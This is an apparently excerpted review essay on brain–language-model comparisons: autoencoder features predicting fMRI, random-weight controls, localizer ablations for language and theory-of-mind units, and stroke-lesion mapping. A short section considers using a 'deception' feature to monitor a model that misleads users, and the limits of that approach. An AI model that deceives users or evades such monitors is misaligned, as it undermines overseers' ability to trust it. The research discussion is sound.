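The better of the two autoencoders is a "Matryoshka" autoencoder. Its first 128 features have to give a rough reconstruction on their own, and each later group fills in what the earlier ones missed. The first group therefore captures widely useful information and the last group captures fine detail. In the language regions, the first 128 features predicted responses better than the other 30,000-plus features combined.

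Lepori and colleagues see this as a deeper correspondence than a brain score alone would imply, because the brain appears to share the model's main features but not its quirks. They also give the less interesting explanation that a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it may show only broad tuning even if single neurons respond to something much more specific.

Another problem is that the study used only 200 sentences. About 95% of the first 128 features were active on at least one of them, compared with 24% of the 24,576 features in the last group. Lepori and colleagues reply that this still leaves 5,921 active features in the last group, and that every group has 37 to 51 features active on at least 50 sentences. The later groups therefore had something to offer the regression, but a feature active on a quarter of the sentences isn't rare. A feature active on only one sentence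 could not have helped, because that sentence can't be in both the training and test data. The study therefore shows that general features predict brain responses better than the more common specific features do, but it barely tests the rare ones.

### Semantic features and the map of the cortex

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4 classify the features as semantic, syntactic, lexical, predictive or other. Two human annotators checked a sample and relabelled 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic. The brain data came from eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories, with whole stories held out for testing.

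In the best layer of GPT-2 XL, the semantic features alone reached a correlation of 0.285 with brain activity, which is 94% of the 0.304 that all the features reached together.

| Predictors | Correlation | Share of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic features (41% of the total) | 0.285 | 94% |
| A language model's answers to about 100 questions about the text | 0.278 | 91% |
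| Principal components of the raw activity | 0.251 | 83% |
| Random features with the same total variance as the semantic ones | 0.213 | 70% |
| The same number of random features | 0.198 | 65% |
| Ratings of single words, such as how concrete they are | 0.194 | 64% |
| All the non-semantic features | 0.189 | 62% |

Semantic features predicted brain responses clearly better than random ones, so the number of features alone does not explain the result. Non-semantic features reach 62% by themselves, so the two sets overlap in what they predict, and the 94% for semantic features does not limit the contribution of the rest to 6%. The question-based method, which needs no autoencoder, did about as well as the semantic features, with no significant difference.

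Testing where features predict brain responses is more informative. Before looking at their results, Guo and colleagues used three earlier lines of brain research to predict which of five regions would respond to each of five kinds of meaning. For example, they expected emotion features to predict responses in the anterior temporal and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, and place features to predict responses in the angular gyrus. They marked 10 of the 25 pairings as likely. Of the 7 pairings that were significant, 6 were among those 10, which would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time. The rank correlation between the predicted and observed patterns was 0.72 for the features, compared with 0.38 for principal components and 0.31 for word ratings.

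This test could have failed, and two of the simpler methods did much worse on it. But the three lines of research are less independent than they appear, because Alexander Huth co-wrote two of the studies behind the predictions as well as the paper that released the recordings. The reporting also contains errors. The text lists eight significant pairings but gives the total as seven. It also reports that removing the semantic features lowered the squared correlation by 0.14, which is impossible because the full model's squared correlation was only 0.092 and could not fall below zero. The results need independent replication before anyone relies on the details.

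The random features came from the trained model, so the comparison shows that semantic features predict brain responses better than the model's other features. It doesn't show that training was necessary, because none of the baselines was a network with random weights.

### A few dozen dimensions, and a random GPT-2

In an October 2026 study that did not use an autoencoder, Paris and Finn found that 1–3% of a model's dimensions are enough to predict brain activity. Their method, reduced-rank regression, first predicts brain activity from all the dimensions. It then finds the few directions in the model that account for most of those predictions, and fits a new regression using only them. In recordings from electrodes in nine people listening to a podcast, about 20 directions were enough on average, whereas hundreds of principal components were generally needed. Directions found in some participants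 also worked for a participant left out of the fitting, and they partly transferred between datasets.

Paris and Finn interpret the gap between the two methods as a difference in how brains and models organise information, while Lepori and colleagues see a correspondence. The findings are compatible. A feature can help rebuild many different sentences without lying along one of the directions in which activity varies most, and 128 general features could easily contain the 20 or so directions that matter. But the conclusion depends heavily on what a researcher counts as a model's main dimensions.

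Some of the information in the directions that Paris and Finn found is simple. In all three datasets, a word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word were easier to read from a small number of these directions than from the same number of principal components. The loudness of the speech was sometimes easier to read too. The models received only a transcript, so the directions must have carried something in the text that varies with loudness. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance of audio models*, found something similar in models trained on audio. Simple features of speech accounted for most of these models' match with the brain, though the models also captured some meaning that lower-level features could not explain.

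Paris and Finn included a GPT-2 with random weights among their six model conditions, but the 1–3% figure covers them all together, with no separate figure for the random network. The number of recording sites that each network predicted significantly is more revealing. These are the counts for the middle layer:

| Recordings | Random GPT-2 | Trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, electrodes | 128 | 467 |
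| Film, electrodes | 37 | 172 |
| Stories, fMRI voxels | 307,353 | 334,932 |

Training made a large difference with electrodes, but with fMRI the random network predicted 92% as many voxels as the trained one, and more than GloVe word vectors did (229,249). These counts do not show how accurate the predictions were, so the trained network may have predicted the same voxels much better. Still, Lepori and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both relied on fMRI, the kind of recording in which a significant prediction is the weakest evidence that a network has learned anything.

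### Interpretable features in networks that learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the missing random-weight control for interpretability, though not for brain data. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it, and the researchers tested whether the description could be used to predict where else the feature would be active.

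The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

This may be because a random layer preserves sparse structure already present in its input. Suppose a word's vector is x = Fs, where s is a list of properties with only a few active at once, and the columns of F are their directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix R produces Rx = (RF)s. The directions have changed but s has not, and an autoencoder can recover it. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear layers also preserve this sparsity and may strengthen it. The features would then be real properties of the text that the network did not learn.

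The features did differ in kind between random and trained networks. In random networks, they tended to respond to a single word or a few words at every depth. In trained networks, they became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect if they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but that a high interpretability score can't show that they have.

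Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the same layer that Lepori and colleagues used. In one version, training could move each feature's direction only a limited distance from a random starting point. The features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 with normal training, and did equally well in a test of editing facts in the model. The limit was loose, however, which weakens this evidence against autoencoders. A direction could still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point, where 1 is a perfect match. When the directions were fixed at their random starting points, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, which is still high for random directions.

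Normal training doesn't always produce the same set of features either. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Autoencoders trained with the penalty described above were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of active features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of what the model uses.

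### "The cortex uses these features too, so they are real"

An autoencoder never sees brain data, so if its features predict activity in the cortex, they seem unlikely to be accidents of its training. But a match with the brain rules out only some of the ways a feature can fail to be real. The feature might reflect nothing in the text, its label might be wrong, or the model might not use it.

Brain data are good evidence against the first possibility. When Lepori and colleagues split their sentences into halves and repeated the analysis on each, 11 of the 15 most frequently chosen features were the same, which is more overlap than noise would produce.

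These results are weaker evidence about labels. Two of the features that often predicted the language network are active on the first token of a text. Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, so activity of 1 on the first token becomes 0.1 in a ten-token sentence and about 0.07 in a fifteen-token one. Every sentence had the same number of words, and rare words split into more tokens, so a lower average indicates rarer words. The brain also responds to rare words, so these features predict cortical responses for a reason unrelated to what activates them in the model. Lepori and colleagues noticed this and labelled the features "token count", but a less obvious case would be easy to miss. Guo and colleagues' map is better evidence for labels, though only for broad groups of them, because a few mislabelled features among hundreds would hardly change the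 map. For example, it supports the claim that features labelled as emotional tend to concern emotion.

Brain data provide the least evidence about whether the model uses the features. The model's raw activity predicted brain responses about as well as the features did, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either description of the model. If the features were the cortex's own categories, predicting a voxel should take fewer features than raw dimensions, but in the language regions the regressions selected about as many of each. Features from two training runs could also differ from each other yet predict brain responses equally well. Guo and colleagues report that their scores barely changed across three runs, which shows that the feature set as a whole performs consistently but not that any particular feature would reappear.

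Because the brain responds to words, a feature that merely tracks particular words may predict brain responses almost as well as a feature the model uses. If the first had a 70% chance of predicting some voxels and the second had an 80% chance, a successful prediction would raise the probability that the model uses the feature from 0.5 to only 0.53. Researchers could find the real figures by training an autoencoder on a copy of Gemma with random weights and running the same regressions on its features. If the trained model's features predicted brain responses much better, the argument would be considerably stronger.

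### Rare features and deception

Safety claims often depend on features that are far more specific than "people" or "emotions". For example, a researcher might propose treating activity in a feature labelled "deception" as a warning. If that feature is active in one ordinary sentence in a thousand, the chance that it is active in at least one of 200 sentences is only 18%. A brain study with 200 sentences therefore usually couldn't test whether the feature predicts brain responses.

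Results for an autoencoder's common features may not hold for its rare ones, even though the same autoencoder found both. Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some active in about one case in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including the Matryoshka kind, recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, so anyone who checked only the common features would have concluded that the autoencoders worked well.

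Unlike these features, real ones are not independent of one another, so the percentages may not apply to them. The bias towards frequent features probably does apply, because a rarely active feature contributes little to the average reconstruction error. Success on common features is therefore a poor guide to success on rare ones, whether it is measured with brain responses or in another way.

A brain study with many more sentences about lying might show that a "deception" feature and some part of the cortex both respond when a text describes a lie. That would support the label in that limited sense, but it would not show that the feature is active when the model itself deceives someone. The model could also use a deception feature that has no counterpart in the cortex. Both questions need experiments on the model to test whether the feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained, whether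 it is active when the model misleads a user without mentioning deception, and whether suppressing it changes what the model does.

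## Brain-imaging localizers used to find units in language models

Localizer studies use a contrast from brain imaging to pick out units in a model, then remove those units to test whether the model depends on them. The approach would be valuable for safety if it worked for reasoning about other minds, because a system has to represent what someone believes to deceive them strategically. So far it has worked best for language, and even there researchers dispute what the result means.

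### How localizers work in people

To find a person's language network, researchers scan the person's brain while they read sentences and strings of non-words. Both require looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The voxels that respond more to the sentences lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal cortex.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. Its standard localizer uses ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. In a false-belief story, someone might leave an umbrella by the door and not see a flatmate move it to a cupboard. In a false-photograph story, a photograph might still show the umbrella by the door after the flatmate has moved it. Both require the reader to distinguish an outdated version of events from the facts, but the outdated version is someone's belief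 only in the false-belief story. Comparing brain responses to the two kinds of story picks out regions where the temporal and parietal lobes meet and along the midline of the brain.

Researchers trust these localizers because other evidence supports them. Brain damage has impaired some patients' language but not their reasoning. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) also cites studies showing that the brain's language network is selective for language over music. For theory of mind, stories about moral intent and economic games activate the same region as false-belief stories. But some critics think the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on fMRI, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) mention in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*

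### The "LLM Language Network"

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, all taken from the human localizer. They recorded each unit's activity at the output of every transformer block, the repeated stage from which these models are built. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total. For each unit, they compared the size of its activity in the two conditions using Welch's t-test:

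t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances in the two conditions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit's activity averages 2.0 for sentences and 1.5 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 in each condition. With 240 stimuli of each kind, t is about 5.5.

The researchers selected the 1% of units with the highest t-values (1,310 units in Llama 3.1 8B). They set these units' activity to zero and tested the model on three language benchmarks. For comparison, they did the same with three random sets of equal size, drawn from the remaining units.

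The average score across ten models and the three benchmarks fell from 73 to 45 without the selected units, but only to 71 without the random ones. Without the selected units, the drop ranged from 13 points in GPT-2 XL to 39 in Llama 2 13B. On BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, several models then scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B produced "foolfoolfoolfool" without its selected units, but completed the phrase correctly without random ones.

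The selected units also responded more to new sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic or computer code, as the human language network does. They predicted brain activity better than random units when the researchers used a small fraction of the model's units, but the difference was not significant at 1%, the fraction removed in the main experiment.

Removing a model's language units makes it fail at every task, which does not match the human case. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the model can no longer understand any instruction. The experiment therefore can't show that the units serve only language.

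### Could a few outlier units explain the deficits?

Hanna and colleagues offer a less interesting explanation, that removing a few units with unusually large activity could ruin a model's language ability even if it had no language network. In many language models, a few units have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for differences in activity is likely to select these units, and just storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Setting any unit to zero may also do harm unrelated to its function, because later layers rarely receive a zero from it in normal operation.

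However, large activity alone does not raise t, because multiplying all of a unit's activity by 20 multiplies the top and bottom of the t formula equally. For an outlier to have a high t, its responses to sentences and non-words must also differ reliably. That is plausible, since strings of non-words are unlike almost anything in ordinary text and probably change the activity of many units.

The results for Gemma 2B fit the outlier explanation. Removing 46 selected units lowered its score from 70 to 45, and removing 368 lowered it only a little further, to 38. Removing 46 random units made almost no difference. A compact language network could also produce this pattern, so the fairest comparison would be to remove equally active units that do not distinguish sentences from non-words.

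The effect of removing units also depends on where researchers remove them. Each block adds its result to a running total and passes the total on, so zeroing a unit at a block's output also erases what earlier blocks added to that unit. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that removing units from these running totals degraded performance indiscriminately, while removing random units inside the blocks reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

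Hanna and colleagues looked instead for circuits. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 85% of a model's performance on a task. They replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from a similar input that has a different answer, rather than setting it to zero, which would be unnatural. They studied five models on five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement, and five tasks that required reasoning, facts or keeping track of a situation.

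If models had a unified language network, circuits for the language-form tasks should overlap heavily. The median overlap between these circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between them and circuits for other tasks. However, circuits for language-form tasks performed one another's tasks better than they performed other tasks. They may therefore share some mechanisms, but this looks less like a single network than the 2024 result suggested.

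### Shared units for grammatical agreement

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used a narrower contrast. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they compared grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones and selected the 1% of units in seven models whose responses differed most. The selection was reliable. When they selected units separately from two halves of the sentences, the two sets overlapped by 63–95%, depending on the phenomenon.

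They also tested a version of the outlier objection by randomly labelling half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical". If the method selected the same outliers whatever the contrast, the overlap should have stayed high, but it fell to about 1%. This result does not rule out outliers that respond to a real difference between the conditions, or show how much damage removing equally active units would do.

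Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The averages for individual models varied widely:

| Model | Drop without selected units, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 5.5 |
| Falcon3 3B | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.8 |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that replacing selected units' activity with its average, instead of zero, did more damage than doing the same to random units, so unnatural zeros can't fully explain the damage. But phenomena whose units were identified more reliably did not show larger deficits, so a localizer can evidently find the same units consistently without finding the ones that matter most.

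Different kinds of agreement, such as "the keys are" and "these keys", shared 15–23% of their selected units with each other but only 6–8% with other grammatical phenomena. Among 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. Some of the overlap may reflect a response to unexpected words, because units that responded to replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether the shared units in particular affect performance on several kinds of agreement.

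### Looking for units that handle other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the theory-of-mind localizer on ten models. They tested how removing units affected performance on ToMi, a set of short stories in which someone moves an object. The table shows accuracy on questions about false beliefs.

| Model | Intact | Without theory-of-mind units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 76.6% |
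| Gemma 1.1 7B | 78.8% | 62.8% | 72.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.6% | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.8% | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 50.2% | 49.8% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.8% | 20.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 16.9% |

Only the first four models showed the expected pattern, a clear drop that was larger than the drop from random removal. In Qwen2.5 3B, random removal caused a far larger drop.

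Even a clear drop in false-belief accuracy is hard to interpret, because a model that always names the object's real location gets every false-belief question wrong and every true-belief question right. Phi-3.5 Mini's answers shifted towards this pattern after either kind of removal, and its true-belief accuracy rose from 86% to at least 97%. The removal may have made the model default to the real location instead of damaging a specific ability to reason about beliefs.

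*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The researchers used the same theory-of-mind localizer and a mathematical one contrasting hard sums with easy ones. Besides the top 1% of units, they removed random units and a "bottom" 1%, meant to be the least active.

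| Test | Result across models |
|---|---|
| Three false-belief benchmarks | Removing the top theory-of-mind units did not do significantly more damage than the controls |
| Three mathematical benchmarks, two with images | Removing the top mathematical units did not do significantly more damage than the controls |
| MATH, one of the mathematical benchmarks | Removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing top or random units |
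| False-belief benchmarks, using the mathematical localizer | Removing top mathematical units did more damage than removing top theory-of-mind units |

The way Jamaa and colleagues defined the bottom units makes the MATH result less surprising. They chose the units with the lowest t, and a strongly negative t means that a unit was more active for easy sums than for hard ones, so the bottom units may well contribute to arithmetic. It is harder to dismiss the failure to beat random units, or the greater damage that removing mathematical units did to false-belief performance.

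Ten stories per condition may be too few. The unit with a t of 5.5 in the earlier example would have a t of only 1.1 with ten stimuli of each kind. Even if no unit distinguished the stories, the top 1% would have a t above roughly 2.6 by chance, and the method would select them. Because it always takes the top 1%, it cannot return an empty result the way the corrected analysis of the dead salmon did.

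Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, addressed this problem with 1,400 new stimuli. They had GPT-5 write the stimuli, modeled on earlier brain studies of false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral responsibility. They selected only units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1% of the model's units. Their control set contained the same number of units with t closest to zero, which is a better choice than using the units with the lowest t.

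Across 20 models, removing the selected units impaired both theory of mind and pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. The estimated effect on theory of mind was 0.25 on the statistical model's scale, only 0.06 larger than the effect of removing the control units, which were the least selective. This implies that removing the control units did about three-quarters as much damage. The figures for pragmatics were similar, at 0.30 and 0.07.

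Only the false-belief and economic-game localizers clearly outperformed their controls. The communication localizer did not, although it should have been the most relevant to pragmatics. Removing the selected units also impaired entity tracking (following which object is in which box) about as much as social reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared social mechanisms suggestive, which seems right, but the units may largely track objects.

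Sahin, Webb and Frankland's *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) provides a possible reason for the weak results. Working mainly with Qwen2.5 14B, they found attention heads in the middle layers that detect when a representation differs from the current state of the world, and other heads in later layers that retrieve the answer. The model uses the same mechanism for false beliefs, false photographs and some tasks that don't use natural language.

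If so, the standard localizer subtracts much of what it is supposed to find. A unit that does the same job for beliefs and photographs has a t-value near zero, so the localizer misses it, and it may end up in a control set. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also perform some computations specific to beliefs.

### Choosing units by their effects

Models may have specialised parts that a weak localizer misses. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found clearer specialisation by choosing units according to their estimated effect on the model's answer. They used pairs of problems such as "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost", each followed by a question about how Ali feels. A unit's score is the difference in its activity between the two problems, multiplied by how sensitive the answer is to that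 activity.

They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of units and replaced their activity with activity from the alternative problem. This lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in different domains. Language units were the most selective, with a drop of 20.4 points on other language tasks and less than 0.5 points on tasks in different domains. The drop within the same domain was smallest for social reasoning, at 7.9 points, compared with 2.0 points in different domains.

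This is the best evidence so far that large models partly separate social reasoning from language, mathematics and reasoning about physical objects. Only two of the nine social tasks concerned beliefs or goals, and the others included emotions and social norms, so the evidence does not show a network specifically for reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. The tests also do not show whether units for beliefs differ from units for outdated photographs.

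This method's success does not show that localizers based on activity are valid. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined units for Chinese and English in 17 models and found that the two ways of choosing units can give different results. A unit may be very active for a language but have little effect on how well the model processes it.

### Why the same procedure can work in a brain and fail in a model

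Neighboring parts of the brain tend to have related functions, and the main functional regions are in roughly the same places in different people. When a contrast produces a cluster at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, a neuroscientist can compare it with decades of results from that location. A cluster in an unexpected place would give the neuroscientist reason to doubt the result.

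A unit's number in a model carries no such information. An engineer could reorder the units, rearrange the connections to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Unit 1,742 in Llama also has no special relation to unit 1,742 in Mistral. The models in the localizer studies have no spatial layout, although researchers can build one into a model. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a language model with such a layout, and the model's activity matched the human language network better than it matched motor regions.

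Within one model, a unit number refers to the same position in a running total that every block adds to. This creates a different problem, because an outlier at one position can persist through many blocks and count as a separate unit in each. In the extreme case, the 1,310 units selected in Llama 3.1 8B could be as few as 41 positions, counted repeatedly across 32 blocks.

An fMRI voxel also averages the activity of very many neurons, so one unusual cell can hardly affect it. A localizer in a model, however, ranks single units. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) estimated each neuron's importance to reasoning separately on two halves of the data, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.06. For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.78.

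Another imaging method has had similar problems. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used independent component analysis, which neuroscientists use to find brain regions that are active together. They counted how often the networks found for individual texts resembled ten templates, and got 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in the larger Qwen2.5 3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3 6B. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their work more finely, but the method may just be less suited to them.

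### What would count as a theory-of-mind network

A localizer would first have to find units that respond to beliefs in general. It should find the same units when tested with new stories and with other kinds of material, such as games and conversations. The units should also respond to small changes that alter what a character knows. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and falsely believes it contains chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a variant in which the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but failed the variant. Newer models do much better, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple changes to the format of such tests can still cause frontier models to make mistakes.

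Removing the units would then have to impair reasoning about both true and false beliefs. It should impair this reasoning more than removing equally active units from the same layers does, and the result should hold when researchers replace the units' activity with realistic values instead of zeros. Performance on tasks involving photographs, entity tracking, arithmetic and grammar should remain largely intact. Removing some other set of units should impair performance on those tasks but leave reasoning about beliefs largely intact, completing a double dissociation.

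The most direct test would be to record the units' activity while the model reads a story in which the umbrella's owner watches the flatmate move it, then insert that activity while the model reads the version in which the owner does not see the move. The model should then answer that the owner will look in the cupboard, while its answers about where the umbrella is and what an old photograph shows stay the same. If this worked across many stories and several models, "theory-of-mind network" would be a reasonable name for the units. As with a feature for deception, their activity would still not show whether the model itself was planning to deceive someone.

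## Stroke lesions compared with damage to language models

Localizer studies mostly judge damage to a model by how far its benchmark scores fall. Clinicians record more detail about stroke patients, such as whether a person shown a picture of a sheep says "goat", "sheeb" or nothing, and use scans to see which tissue the stroke destroyed. Several teams have now given damaged language models the same kinds of test. The models make some of the errors that patients make, but the most ambitious of these studies lacks a control needed to conclude much about how the models are organised.

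### Lesion-symptom mapping

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, most often from a stroke. Paul Broca in 1861 and Carl Wernicke in 1874 linked different forms of it to damage in different places. Lesion-symptom mapping does the same with statistics. A neurologist outlines the dead tissue on each patient's scan, and software calculates how much of each region is destroyed. Researchers test whether patients with more damage to a region make more errors. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have damage to some region and correctly name half of a set of pictures, while the other 60 name 80%. Naming then probably depends on that region, or on something that strokes tend to destroy along with it.

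Brain imaging in healthy people can't show that a region plays a causal role in naming, because the region may be active without contributing to the answer. If a stroke destroys the region and naming fails, the case for a causal role is much stronger.

The inference still has weak points. Strokes follow the blood supply, so neighbouring regions often die together. Many patients take the tests years after the stroke, when the brain has had time to reorganise. As the "Donkey Kong transistors" showed, knowing that a part is necessary is not enough to know what it does. Accounts of what each brain region does are also still changing. Mackenzie (2026), in *New study rewrites neuroscience textbooks by solving 150-year-old mystery*, reports on research that revises the role of Wernicke's area, which neuroscientists had mostly linked to understanding speech. Even so, lesion location alone can account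 for more than 60% of the variation in how severe long-term aphasia is, according to work cited in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*.

### The Brain-LLM Unified Model

In that paper, a February 2026 preprint, Julius Fridriksson and colleagues at the University of South Carolina applied this record to language models using a three-step method they call the Brain-LLM Unified Model (BLUM).

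The first step uses only patient data. The team's database covers 410 people with long-term aphasia after a stroke in the left hemisphere. Excluding those without transcribed errors or adequate lesion data left 214 people for a picture-naming test and 184 for a short test of completing sentences and answering simple questions. The team sorted each response into one of seven categories: correct, related in meaning ("goat" for a sheep), related in sound ("sheeb"), related in both ("rat" for a cat), unrelated, an unrecognisable non-word, or no response. A person's error profile is the share of their responses in each category. The team then fitted a linear regression for each of 24 language regions to predict the amount of damage there from the error profile.

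These predictions were only modestly accurate. In patients left out of the fitting, the regressions best predicted damage to the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres. Error profiles from the naming test explained 26% of the variance in that damage, and those from the other test explained 21%. Predictions for most regions were less accurate.

In the second step, the team damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model with 13 billion parameters that can process images as well as text. They altered one of its 40 layers at a time by changing some of the weights *w* to

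w′ = w × (1 + ε),

where ε is a random number that averages zero. A weight of 0.5 becomes 0.9 if ε is 0.8, and −0.1 if ε is −1.2. By varying the layer, the proportion of units affected and the typical size of ε, the team created 7,200 damaged versions. They discarded versions that made almost no errors, almost never responded or made nearly all their errors in one category. That left 1,987 versions for naming and 2,228 for the other test.

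In the third step, the researchers put each damaged model's error profile into the regressions for patients to predict a brain lesion. They also found the five patients with the most similar error profiles and averaged their real lesions. Across the 24 regions, they measured the correlation between the predicted lesion and this average lesion, then compared it with the correlations for random sets of five patients.

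The matched patients gave higher correlations than the random ones in 67.1% of conditions for naming and 68.3% for the other test, compared with about half expected by chance. The average gain in correlation was 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for the other test. The p-values are extremely small, around 10⁻²³ for naming, but they assume independent conditions. Many conditions differ only slightly in noise, and all of them use the same patients, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply.

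### Would any source of errors pass?

The comparison can be written as a formula. For an error profile *p*,

score(p) = r(f(p), N(p)) − the average of r(f(p), R).

Here *f(p)* is the lesion the regressions predict, *N(p)* is the average lesion of the five patients whose profiles are closest to *p*, *R* is the average lesion of five random patients, and *r* is the correlation. The language model only supplies the error profile *p*, so two sources with the same profile get the same score even if their internals differ.

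A program could name pictures by rolling a die and choosing from a list of words for each picture. On a 1, 2 or 3 it names a related object, on a 4 it garbles a sound, and on a 5 or 6 it gives the right answer. About half its responses are semantic errors, a sixth are sound errors and a third are correct. Although the program has no knowledge of language, it would score exactly as well as a damaged language model with the same proportions of responses.

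One would also expect a good score because the team fitted the final regressions to all the patients, including the five used for comparison. Both *f(p)* and *N(p)* therefore use the same data to estimate the typical lesion of patients who make errors like *p*. They should tend to agree wherever patients' errors carry information about their lesions, and the first step had already shown that errors carry such information.

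Fridriksson and colleagues write that the match "is not guaranteed by the method". This is partly true, because a model whose profiles were unlike any patient's might have failed. The result therefore supports a limited finding, that damaged versions of LLaVA often produce profiles within the human range. But this range is very wide. In a larger sample from the same database, the number of correct names ranged from 0 to 175 out of 175, as did the number of failures to respond.

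The preprint's only chance baseline replaces the patients with random ones, but testing whether the result depends on the model requires a control that replaces the model. The researchers could have run the same analysis on random profiles from within the human range, or on the output of a simple program like the one with the die. If those also beat the random patients about two-thirds of the time, the 67% would reflect a property of the stroke patients rather than of the model.

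The same problem affects the paper's anatomical result. For models that made mostly semantic errors, the regressions predicted lesions lower in the brain, along the ventral route that processes meaning, and for models that made mostly sound errors, they predicted lesions along the dorsal route, which helps turn sounds into speech. Patients show this division, and the regressions learned it from their data. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be inherited from the patient data. It is hard to see how else it could arise with linear regressions, since more semantic errors shift the prediction in the same direction whatever produced them.

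The paper says the match between the patients' errors and the model's does not imply a shared mechanism. When *Patterns* published the study in November, Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA* (2026) reported Fridriksson's caution that the patterns of failure correspond, not the actual structures. Fridriksson also said that the approach establishes cause and effect for the first time, whereas earlier comparisons of human and AI language were almost entirely correlational. This is right about each system separately, since strokes caused the patients' errors and noise caused the model's, but the link between the two systems is still a correlation.

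The paper discloses that Fridriksson and a co-author, Jeff Charney, have ownership interests in NXTLLM and ALLT.AI, companies that hold related patents. A company press release, *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026), promoted BLUM as a patented framework with "breakthrough implications" for efficiency, explainability and brain health. These financial interests make a test by an outside group more valuable, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

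### Reproducing individual patients

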